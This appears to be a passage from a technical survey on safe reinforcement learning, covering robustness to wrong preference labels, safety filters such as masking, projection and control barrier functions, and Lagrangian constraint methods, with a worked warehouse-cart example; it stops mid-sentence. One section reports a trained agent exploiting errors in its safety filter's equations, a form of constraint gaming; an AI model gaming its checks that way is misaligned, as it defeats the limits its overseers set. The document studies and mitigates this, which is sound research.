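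*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing the B-Pref benchmark, that the PEBBLE algorithm loses 20% of its performance on control tasks when 10% of the labels are wrong. The loss depends heavily on the task. In the paper's own tests of PEBBLE's reward-learning method, 10% wrong labels lowered the score by 5% on Walker, 20% on getting a simulated humanoid to stand up, and 29% on swinging up a pole.

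### How bias reverses the order

The flip formula also holds when e differs from pair to pair, and e can exceed 50% for some pairs. The warehouse cart's annotators prefer 3 m/s to 2 m/s 73% of the time instead of 0.25%, which has the same effect as a 73% flip rate on this pair. With unlimited labels, the fitted gap converges to 1 in favour of 3 m/s, although the true gap is 6 in favour of 2 m/s. If one comparison in 20 were like this and the annotators were right about all the others, the overall error rate would be below 4%.

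The labels alone don't show how many of them are wrong. Suppose A wins 63.9% of its comparisons with B. A true reward gap of 0.57 in A's favour with no labels flipped would produce this rate, as would a gap of 1 in A's favour with 20% flipped, or a gap of 1 in B's favour with 80% flipped. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that error rates that vary between items generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone.

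Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold when error rates vary, if the average rate is used. That seems safe only when the chance of an error does not depend on what the annotator is judging. Every remedy for wrong labels therefore needs either an assumption about the errors or information from outside the labels.

### Losses that allow for flips

The simplest remedy is to include the flips in the formula that training uses. Instead of the usual loss −log P for a label in favour of A, training minimises

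loss = −log[(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)]

If A wins 63.9% of the labels and e is 20%, this loss is lowest at P = 0.731, which recovers the true gap of 1. It also limits the influence of surprising labels. When the model gives a label a 1% chance, that label has a weight of 0.99 in the score update under the usual loss, but only 0.03 under this loss with e at 20%.

Older versions of this idea assume one flip rate for all pairs. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate flip rate e for each pair from features such as the length of the two responses. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, alternates between updating these estimates and updating the policy. If the estimated e for a pair exceeds 50%, training pushes the policy towards the response labelled as worse, so the method can in principle correct a bias in the labels.

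On HH_Golden with 40% of the labels flipped, Xu and colleagues' method had a win rate of 79%, compared with 27% for ordinary DPO and 49–54% for three other noise-aware losses. But they generated the flips with the same type of formula that the method fits, although they gave the method fewer features. The proof that the flip estimates converge also assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences accurately. On the original UltraFeedback labels, which presumably contain natural errors, the method's win rate was no better than ordinary DPO's.

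Cheng and colleagues compared several general-purpose remedies on control tasks with 30% of the preference labels randomly flipped. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the preferred clip from 100% to 95%. Absolute error and truncated cross-entropy losses limit the influence of very unlikely labels. Adaptive denoising drops up to 30% of the labels, choosing those with the largest losses.

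| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no remedy | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The two methods that select labels did best. Label smoothing had almost no effect, but its target of 95% corresponds to a flip rate of 5%, and the true rate was 30%. Adaptive denoising had a more favourable setting because its limit of 30% matched the true rate.

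### Filtering out unlikely labels

Later methods for control tasks are usually compared with RIME (2024), a filter that uses two thresholds to divide labels into three groups by their loss. The lower threshold comes from a bound on the loss of wrong labels. If no correct label has a loss above ρ, the learned reward gives every correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ). With ρ = 0.1, this is 90%, so a wrong label has a probability of at most 10% and a loss of at least 2.35.

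RIME sets its loss threshold at −ln ρ + ρ/2 plus a margin, where ρ is the largest loss among the labels it classed as trusted at the last update. The margin allows for correct labels that look unlikely when the agent starts to do something new. It starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. RIME trains on labels below the threshold, reverses those with a loss above 6.9 (a probability below 0.1% under the learned reward), and ignores the rest.

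A filter of this kind can recognise bad labels only once the learned reward is reasonable. RIME therefore warm-starts the reward model before any labels arrive by training it to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, RIME's return was 741, compared with 457 without the warm start, 492 without the lower threshold and 693 without the reversals. Averaged over five error rates up to 30%, RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and tied on the sixth.

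A single model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. TREND (Huang et al.) trains three reward models with different starting weights. Each model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss in a batch, and the next model in the circle trains on them. On a hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, this raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%.

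TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations, which the policy learns to imitate before and during preference learning. With 40% of the labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks. On button-pressing, PEBBLE failed completely at this error rate. The three-model filter alone reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. Much of TREND's advantage therefore comes from information that the labels do not contain. With error-prone labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, TREND reached about 90% on opening a drawer but performed poorly on hammering and button-pressing.

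Both filters assume that correct labels fit the learned reward better than wrong ones do. This assumption fails for the cart, because 73% of its annotators' labels wrongly prefer 3 m/s to 2 m/s. Once the learned reward predicts that 73% rate, each wrong label has a loss of 0.31 and each correct one a loss of 1.31. TREND's rule would then keep only wrong labels from a batch of these comparisons. Using three models does not help, because all three learn the same bias. A demonstration at 2 m/s would pull the policy in the right direction, but the learned reward would still favour 3 m/s.

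### Keeping every reward that fits most of the labels

Xie and colleagues propose hypothesis-space batch cutting, which avoids judging individual labels. It starts with all the reward functions that a neural network can represent. Using each label to rule out every reward function that disagrees with it would always keep the true reward if all labels were correct, but a single wrong label would permanently eliminate it.

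The method collects labels in batches, usually of ten, and assumes that at most a fraction γ of each batch is wrong. With γ = 20%, it keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight of the ten labels. A computer cannot list all these functions, so the method searches for 16 of them and plans the agent's actions with their average. It asks for labels only on pairs about which the 16 disagree, since labels on other pairs would rule out few functions.

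With 30% wrong labels, Xie and colleagues' method scored 81% as high on the pole task as it did with perfect labels, compared with 30% for PEBBLE's way of learning rewards. The figures were 91% and 62% on Walker, and 79% and 65% on the humanoid. In these tests, γ was set to the true error rate. In a separate test with 20% wrong labels, setting γ to 30% worked about as well as the correct value, but setting it to zero made performance much worse.

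The proof that the true reward is never ruled out requires the share of wrong labels to stay at or below the ceiling γ in every batch. If γ is 20% and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches of ten labels will exceed the ceiling by containing three or more wrong labels. The chance that ten batches in a row stay within it is 2%. Raising γ to 50% would reduce the share of batches that exceed the ceiling to less than 1%, but each batch would then rule out far fewer reward functions, so the method would need more labels.

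*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movements by gradually refining random noise. Vatsa and colleagues started with policies that could do a task in several ways and used preference labels to favour one of them. In a simulated obstacle course, the share of runs that passed on the preferred side rose from 20% to 88% with correct labels, and to 84% when 30% of the labels were wrong. The effect was smaller on harder tasks such as sorting blocks, where the share rose from 23% to 38% with correct labels and to 33% with 30% wrong. The assumed ceiling on the error rate has to match or slightly exceed the true rate. Vatsa and colleagues knew the true rate when they chose the ceiling for two of the five tasks, but someone with real annotators would have to guess it.

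Batch cutting makes no assumption about which labels are wrong, so its guarantee covers biased errors as well as random ones, as long as the errors stay below the ceiling. But it guarantees only that the true reward remains among the candidates. If the annotators consistently prefer the faster cart, a reward function with the same bias agrees with all ten labels in a batch and also remains, and the labels give no reason to choose the true reward over the biased one.

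### Correcting labels with a few clean ones

The remaining approach is to check a small part of the data carefully. Pan and colleagues assume that 5% of the labels are known to be correct. Their method, CleanRM, works with ratings of single responses, each either good or bad, instead of comparisons. A neural network estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a bad rating, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a good rating. The method then converts each recorded rating r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected one:

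corrected rating = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If both error rates are 20%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. A good response gets 1.33 in 80% of cases and −0.33 in the other 20%, so its corrected rating averages 1. CleanRM adjusts its estimates of μ and ν until the joint distribution of responses and corrected ratings is as close as possible to that of the clean data. It then trains the reward model with a loss that uses the same correction.

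On a dataset of safety ratings, the reward model explained 80% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 65% without correction and 69% with a correction that assumed a single error rate for all responses. A language model policy trained on the corrected reward scored 0.79 on a safety test, compared with 0.67 for one trained on the uncorrected reward. Pan and colleagues created the errors artificially, and nobody seems to have tried the method on robot trajectories.

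A simpler correction can also help. El Mansouri and colleagues tested reward models on problems with known answers and estimated one pair of error rates for each model. One reward model rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of incorrect ones. Correcting for these errors raised the accuracy of a small language model trained on its rewards from 53% to 59%.

CleanRM's guarantee requires μ + ν to be less than 1 for every response, which rules out exactly the cases where bias reverses the order. For example, a 73% error rate in both directions would give a sum of 1.46. Clean labels can still expose such a bias, but only if they include the comparisons it affects. If one clip in 1,000 shows somebody stepping in front of the cart, a random clean set of 50 comparisons has less than a 10% chance of including such a clip. Checking behaviour that the current policy favours and few labels cover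 makes more sense than sampling at random, because an inflated score does the most damage there.

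## How a hard constraint is enforced on a learning agent

A hard constraint has to hold at every step, including early in training, when an agent acts almost at random. It is usually enforced by a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a constraint before it reaches the machine. A Lagrange multiplier puts an adjustable penalty on constraint violations during training, but does not block individual actions.

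A filter for a known constraint does not use the learned reward. If mistaken labels lead the warehouse cart's policy to request 3 m/s at every step, the filter still holds the cart to a safe speed, as long as the filter's assumptions are correct.

### Masking, projection and backup controllers

Every filter needs a test of whether an action is safe in the current state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this test as φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the action is verified as safe and 0 otherwise. The test may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Filters differ mainly in how they handle actions that fail the test.

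Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. It takes the policy's probabilities, sets those of the forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest:

π_mask(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s)

Suppose the cart's policy would choose 1, 2 and 3 m/s with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. If masking removes 3 m/s, the policy chooses 1 m/s 25% of the time and 2 m/s 75% of the time. Masking is easiest with a short list of actions, because a program can test each one. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the policy's whole output range to fit the allowed range.

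Projection lets the policy propose any action and returns the nearest allowed one:

a_safe = the b that minimises ‖b − a‖², subject to φ(s, b) = 1

If the cart could drive at any speed, the highest speed from which it could stop within 1.5 m would be √(2 × 2 × 1.5), or about 2.45 m/s. Projection would reduce a 3 m/s command to 2.45 m/s and leave a 2 m/s command unchanged.

Projecting a forbidden action onto the nearest allowed one does not necessarily give a good action. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a site with a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit and energy storage. Before any training, random actions corrected by projection scored 86% as well as a trained agent with no safety layer. A simple hand-written rule scored 97%. Using projection for small corrections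 and the rule for large ones scored 92%.

The hand-written rule is an example of a backup controller. A shield with a backup controller runs the proposed action if it passes the test and the backup's action otherwise. For the cart, the backup could be full braking. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a shield that simulates the proposed action followed by the backup's actions, and accepts the proposal only if the simulated run reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

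### Why checking the next step is not enough

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s when somebody steps out 1.5 m ahead and stands still. The policy sends ten commands a second, and the next two are to accelerate at 1 m/s². After those two commands, the cart is moving at 2.2 m/s and the person is 1.08 m away. A filter that checked only for a collision in the next tenth of a second would have accepted both commands. But the cart now needs 1.21 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid hitting the person.

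A filter therefore has to keep the machine inside a set of states that it never has to leave. Control theorists call such a set controlled-invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one action is certain to keep the machine in it. Oh and colleagues write Ω* for the largest such set that contains no failures, and count an action as safe only if every possible next state is also in Ω*. If d is the distance to the person and v is the cart's speed, Ω* contains every state in which d is at least v²/4, the cart's stopping distance.

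The simulating shield keeps the cart inside this set. It allows the first command to accelerate because the cart could speed up for one step and still stop within 1.31 m. Following the second command and then stopping would take 1.43 m, but only 1.30 m is left, so the shield applies the brakes and the cart stops 0.19 m from the person.

A shorter look-ahead gives a weaker guarantee. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that simulates one step of a power grid and replaces any action that would overload a line. In simulations of a small grid, the shield lengthened the average run from 164 to 188 steps out of a possible 200, so some runs still ended early. A one-step check can still let the agent reach a state where every available action overloads a line.

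In a steelworks, the delayed consequences come from the production schedule. Melting a batch of scrap commits the plant to refining and casting it within fixed times, even if electricity becomes expensive. *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch* (Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that every allowed action leaves at least one allowed action at the next step if the processing times meet certain conditions. One condition is that refining a batch never takes longer than the fastest possible melting of the next, so the refining furnace is free when the next batch is ready. In simulations with real data, the method caused no process losses and cut electricity costs by 49% compared with rule-based scheduling.

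### Filtering one command with a control barrier function

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a single number, h, which is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the cart,

h = d − v²/(2b)

where b is the braking deceleration of 2 m/s². This is the distance that would be left between the cart and the person after an emergency stop. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

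ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. When h is large it can fall quickly, but when it reaches zero it cannot fall further, so a system that starts inside the set stays there. For a controller that acts in steps, the equivalent condition is that h at the next step is at least (1 − η) times its current value, for some η between 0 and 1.

The filter looks for the command u that is closest to the policy's proposal and meets the condition:

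minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where x is the state. If ḣ depends linearly on the command, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. With only one constraint, as Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) show in *CBF-RL*, no solver is needed. The filter keeps a proposal that meets the condition and otherwise shifts it just far enough to meet it.

For the cart at 2 m/s, with the person 1.5 m ahead and a proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s², the calculation goes as follows:

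1. The margin is h = 1.5 − 2²/4 = 0.5 m.
2. Driving forward reduces d at a rate of v, and an acceleration of u lengthens the stopping distance at a rate of vu/b. Together these give ḣ = −v − vu/b = −2 − u.
3. With α = 1 per second, the condition is −2 − u ≥ −0.5, so u can be at most −1.5.
4. The proposal of +1 fails, and the nearest command that passes is −1.5. The filter makes the cart brake at 1.5 m/s².

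The simulating shield would have let the cart accelerate for one more step and then braked at 2 m/s². The barrier filter intervenes later when α is larger. At α = 4 it would hold the cart's speed constant, and at α = 6 it would accept the proposal. If h is correct and the time steps are short, any of these values keeps the cart safe, so designers can choose α for comfort.

Yang and colleagues prove that applying the continuous condition in discrete steps adds an error that becomes negligible as the steps get shorter. In the example, after a tenth of a second of braking at 1.5 m/s², h is 0.452 m, just above the 0.45 m that the step-by-step condition requires.

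### What filtering does to learning

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement with a random safe action on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor (a drone with four propellers). They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each. None of the filtered agents violated a constraint, while unfiltered agents still did after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average. Penalising the agent whenever the filter intervened improved both replacement and projection, which then did better than the unfiltered agents' average.

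The penalty helps because projection hides information from the learner. In the cart example, the filter turns proposals to accelerate at 0.5, 1 or 2 m/s² into the same braking command. All three earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell that 0.5 was closest to being acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

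A designer can treat a projection filter, which corrects the policy's proposed action, as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the learner sees only the results. In the second, training also calculates how a change in the proposal alters the final action. Aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same final action, does more harm in the second case because small changes to a forbidden proposal may not alter the final action, which leaves training without a signal. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores that signal. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports that aliasing stalled four of ten training runs until such a penalty was added.

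### Whether a filtered agent can still learn the best safe policy

Many researchers have assumed that a filter lowers the performance an agent can eventually reach. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. Apart from technical requirements, the theorem has these conditions:

- The set Ω* contains at least one state and includes its own boundary, and every training episode starts inside it.
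- The environment's transition probabilities and the reward function do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

Under these conditions, the agent never leaves Ω* during training, whatever policies it tries. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed, bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. If a policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

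The last result holds because a perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the learner can still find the best one. The filter also makes every other policy safe, so the learner cannot score higher by breaking the constraint.

The theorem's safety guarantee doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds even for a reward learned from mistaken labels. The other two results need a fixed reward, but many preference-based systems update theirs as new labels arrive. Those two results also concern the policy that is best under the training reward, which may not have the highest true value. The filter also must not be too strict. A filter that limited the cart to 1 m/s would be safe but would rule out 2 m/s, the speed with the highest true value.

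A perfect filter is hard to build because, as Oh and colleagues note, the exact method for computing Ω* does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. They tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or obstacles. One, the simulating shield, allowed no violations in five training runs on each task, because the car could always stop safely. The other, a neural network that estimated whether each state was safe, allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

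### What happens when the filter comes off

The theorem assumes the filter stays on after training. Yang and colleagues tested what happens without the filter. They used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles, and trained versions of it with a barrier filter, a reward penalty for unsafe proposals, both, or neither. The table shows how often each version reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

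| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was turned off, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent trained with no protection. The filter had prevented collisions during training, so the agent had little chance to learn to avoid them. The agent trained with only the penalty did almost as well as the agent trained with both, so the penalty accounts for most of the safe behaviour that remained without a filter. Training with the filter made more difference when the agent's movements included random disturbances. With the filter off, the agent trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time under these disturbances, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with only the penalty.

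*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on a real four-wheeled robot. After training with a filter, the robot drove through the obstacle area once the filter was off. Gradually reducing the filter's influence during training taught it to avoid the obstacle without the filter. In contrast to Yang and colleagues' results, a penalty alone did not teach the robot to reach the goal or avoid the obstacle. This may be because Yang and colleagues also rewarded progress towards the goal, while Guerrier and colleagues rewarded only arrival.

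Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both methods and ran it without a filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's state make filters hard to use on real hardware. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. However, even their best unfiltered agent failed in 7% of simulated tests, so training with a filter cannot replace running one when a limit must always hold.

### A safety layer for a battery

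In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) trained a policy to trade electricity with a simulated 2.5 MW grid battery. A mask keeps the charge between 2% and 98%, reduces the maximum power as the battery ages, and stops the power from changing by more than 20% of its rated value per hour. A projection step catches any forbidden request that gets past the mask. A separate economic module discourages unprofitable trades but has no role in safety.

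Chen and colleagues then switched off parts of the system without retraining the policy. The table gives averages over five trained policies, each making 6,720 hourly decisions in a period when price differences were small.

| Active parts | Forbidden requests | Violations of the hourly limit | Profit per two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, projection and economic module | 0 | 0 | $18.04 |
| Projection and economic module | 2,259 | 0 | $17.28 |
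| Economic module only | 2,257 | 23 | $14.31 |
| None | 2,411 | 23 | $13.00 |

Without the mask, the policy made a forbidden request in about a third of its decisions, and the projection corrected all of them. Removing both safety layers led to violations and reduced profit by about a fifth. The limits may still reduce profit, because a policy trained without them might have earned more. A conventional planner with the same forecasts earned $22.94, which differs from the full system's result by less than the typical variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues do not claim a guarantee beyond the conditions they tested.

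### What the guarantee depends on

A filter's guarantee requires a correct model of the machine, accurate sensing, and at least one allowed action at every step.

Suppose the floor is slippery and the cart can brake at only 1 m/s², but the filter still uses 2 m/s². If the cart is moving at 2 m/s and a person is 1.5 m ahead, the filter calculates a margin of 0.5 m. The true margin is −0.5 m, so the cart hits the person at 1 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

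A learning agent can make such errors worse by seeking out the situations in which they occur. In Ceusters and colleagues' simulation, heat production had to match demand. The trained agent saved money by pushing production to the limit the filter allowed, which exploited errors in the filter's equations. The average mismatch was 2.3% of the range of demand with projection and 8.1% without a safety layer. This is the same problem as over-optimising a learned reward, except that the errors are in the constraint model.

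Good average accuracy is therefore not enough. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) points out that a model of a power network can be accurate on average and still make large errors during sudden changes or near the limits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, reports a similar weakness in a projection layer for a power system. The layer reduced violations but still let the voltage exceed its limit by up to about 1% of the nominal value. That was within the acceptable operating range, but the review concludes that such a layer needs a fallback to give a hard guarantee.

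Kushwaha and Biron fitted models of simulated robots to recorded data and added a safety margin meant to cover 95% of prediction errors. On new data from the policy that had generated the recordings, the margin worked as intended. On data from the policies that the agents later learned, it covered as little as 3% of errors. The original policy had hardly varied its actions in any given state, so the effects of action and state could not be told apart in the data. The model of a quadrotor wrongly predicted that more thrust from one motor would push the drone down.

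Recording data with much more random variation in the actions raised coverage to 88–96% on the quadrotor tasks. Recalculating the margins without improving the model also restored coverage, but made them 5 to 13 times larger. On simulated walking and running tasks, the filter still let the agent exceed the speed limit on up to 2.4% of steps, and with a margin large enough to pass a safety test, the agent lost most of its reward.

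Kushwaha and Biron test safety without relying on the model. They fix a list of margins in advance, run the complete system on new episodes with each margin, and use the results to bound the chance of an unsafe episode. Of 120 policies trained by other methods, 114 passed with filters added, compared with 78 without. This statistical guarantee is useful but weaker than a hard constraint.

Wrong sensor readings have the same effect as a wrong model. If the cart's sensor reports 1.5 m when the person is 0.9 m away, the filter calculates a margin of 0.5 m at 2 m/s, but the true margin is −0.1 m. Krasowski and colleagues assume that measurement errors have a known limit, which lets designers allow for the worst case. If the sensor can overstate distances by up to 0.2 m, subtracting 0.2 m from every reading keeps the cart safe and lowers its top speed from 2.45 to 2.28 m/s. This correction does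 not help if the sensor misses the person.

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, the agent may have no allowed action. If the cart is moving at 3 m/s when the person appears 1.5 m ahead, h is −0.75 m. With α = 1, the barrier condition requires braking at 2.5 m/s², but the brakes can provide only 2 m/s².

Many filters allow a violation at a high penalty when no action meets the condition. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that the constraint is then hard while an allowed action exists and soft otherwise. Filters that plan several steps ahead can instead continue with the last plan that met all the constraints, if that plan ends in a safe state.

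Designers can check for some of these problems before training. Kushwaha and Biron divide the largest change in h that the actuators can cause in one step by the safety margin. The filter worked on a navigation task where this ratio was 1.38 and failed on another where it was 0.91, which means the actuators could not make up the margin in one step.

Constraints can also conflict. If the cart carries a load that topples under braking harder than 1 m/s², no command in the worked example satisfies both constraints, because avoiding the person requires braking at 1.33 m/s² or more. Setting b to 1 m/s² in the formula for h prevents this conflict. The cart's top speed falls to about 1.7 m/s, but it can then always stop in time without toppling its load.

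## How preference reward is weighed against a constraint

Designers can combine a learned reward with a constraint in three main ways. A fixed penalty subtracts a set amount of reward for each violation. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty that rises or falls during training until violations match a budget. Under strict priority, the learned reward is used only to choose among feasible policies, so no amount of reward can offset a violation. How much the annotators influence the rate of violations differs greatly among these methods.

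### Fixed penalties

With a fixed penalty λ on each violation, the agent maximises R̂ − λc. The warehouse cart's annotators score 3 m/s one point higher than 2 m/s, so a penalty of 0.8 leaves 3 m/s ahead by 0.2, and the cart drives too fast on every run. If random flips reverse 20% of the labels, the fitted gap between the two speeds shrinks to 0.57, and the same penalty keeps the cart at 2 m/s. Cleaning up the labels would then cause the violation, because it would restore the annotators' full preference for the dangerous speed in the learned reward.

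The learned reward is hard to weigh against a constraint because it has no natural unit. The difference in reward between two options measures how consistently people choose one over the other, which may not match how much better that option is.

| Labels that favour 3 m/s over 2 m/s | Fitted gap | Cart's speed with a penalty of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 64% (73% before 20% flips) | 0.57 | 2 m/s |
| 73% | 1.0 | 3 m/s |
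| 88% | 2.0 | 3 m/s |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3 m/s |

More careful annotators could therefore make a penalty too small, while the designers see only that their reward model has become more accurate.

A very large penalty can make the agent too cautious. In every row of the table, a penalty of 1,000 would stop the cart from choosing 3 m/s. But suppose again that the speed controller is faulty, so a command for 2 m/s sometimes produces 3 m/s. If this happened more than about once in 1,000 commands, the agent would choose 1 m/s instead, even though by the true values 2 m/s is the better command until the fault rate reaches 17%. A penalty of 7 would make the agent switch to 1 m/s at the correct fault rate, because it lowers the score of 3 m/s from 2 to its true value of −5. But to find that number, the designers would have to know the harm of a collision in units of the learned reward, and those units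 can change with the next batch of labels.

Penalty weights transfer poorly between tasks, even when the reward is known. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a range of weights in five simulated environments. The largest weight that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level ranged from 1 to 30 across the environments. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers can usually find a suitable weight only by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt. In one of their examples, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, but a Lagrange multiplier did so with 15 of 20 step sizes. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty weight that worked.

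### The multiplier as an exchange rate

Let R̂(π) be the average learned reward under a policy π, C(π) its average cost and d the budget. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = R̂(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training looks for the policy whose minimum L over all λ ≥ 0 is largest. If a policy exceeds the budget, C(π) − d is positive, so raising λ lowers L without limit. If a policy keeps within the budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the policy's learned reward. The solution is therefore the feasible policy with the highest learned reward.

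The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d). Moving λ downhill with a step size η gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

so λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls when there is slack.

A violation is worthwhile only if it gains more than the multiplier λ in learned reward. Once λ has settled, it equals the reward that each extra unit of budget would add. With a budget of d violations per run, the cart's best learned reward is 1 + d, because a run at 3 m/s gains 1 over a run at 2 m/s, so λ is 1. It would be 0.57 with 20% flips and 4.6 with the near-unanimous annotators in the table. Because λ adapts to the annotators' scale, the designers set only the budget, and random flips no longer change how often the cart breaks the limit.

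But the cart still breaks the limit. Suppose the budget is 0.1, η is 1, λ starts at 0, and training updates λ after every run. The cart drives its first two runs at 3 m/s, which raises λ to 0.9 and then to 1.8. Now 2 m/s scores higher, and each run without a violation lowers λ by 0.1. If the cart takes the slower speed when the two tie at λ = 1, it makes nine runs at 2 m/s before λ is back at 0.9. Then it drives at 3 m/s again, and the cycle repeats. One run in ten breaks the limit, which meets the budget exactly but doesn't protect a person who steps out during that run.

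No single value of λ produces this mixture. Below 1 the cart always drives at 3 m/s, above 1 it never does, and at 1 it has no reason to prefer either speed. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe the same difficulty for an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a point between them. No fixed weighting of the rewards produces this behavior. They instead give the policy the current λ as an input and keep updating λ after training. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements as a long-run average with probability 1. With this method, the cart would still make regular runs at 3 m/s when working in a warehouse.

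Multipliers also tend to overshoot, as λ did when it jumped to 1.8. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the standard update behaves like integral control because λ accumulates past violations, which makes it slow to respond and to come back down. They add one term for the current violation and another for its trend. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic term that makes λ respond gradually. Without that term, L is linear in λ for a fixed policy, so the value of λ that minimises L jumps from one extreme to the other when the average cost crosses the budget.

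A lower average cost can also hide bad runs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that, in training a simulated car, Stooke and colleagues' method had an average cost of 13.7 per run, compared with 19.9 for an agent with no constraint. But the 1% of its runs with the highest costs had costs of 83 or more, compared with 68 or more for the unconstrained agent.

Setting the budget to zero fixes this in the simple cart example, because λ rises until the cart slows down and then stays constant. However, costs are never negative, so with a zero budget the update can never lower λ. If a task involves occasional accidental violations, the penalty keeps growing until it far outweighs the reward. This may be why Lagrangian methods became unstable and failed to earn a reasonable reward in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), which cut the budget from the usual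 25 to zero.

Some methods replace the single multiplier with a neural network that sets a separate multiplier for each state, which brings them closer to enforcing a limit at every step. But *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a network can wrongly penalise safe states near a hazard, and that an earlier version oscillated during training.

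### Safe RLHF: separate labels for help and harm

In the methods described so far, the cost is a simple count. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies a multiplier to language models, where both the cost and the reward have to come from people's judgements. Several later methods build on it.

Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer may be judged more helpful and a refusal more harmless. If annotators were asked only which response is better, each would have to decide how to weigh the two. Agreement between annotators was 61.7% with a single question, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety with separate questions.

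Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a cost model C on the harm labels. The safe and unsafe marks set zero cost as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which comparisons alone cannot do. Training treats each mark as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on that boundary, so unsafe responses get positive costs and safe ones get negative costs.

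The original aim was a limit on every response y to every prompt x:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for all x and y

Dai and colleagues considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and replaced it with a limit on the average:

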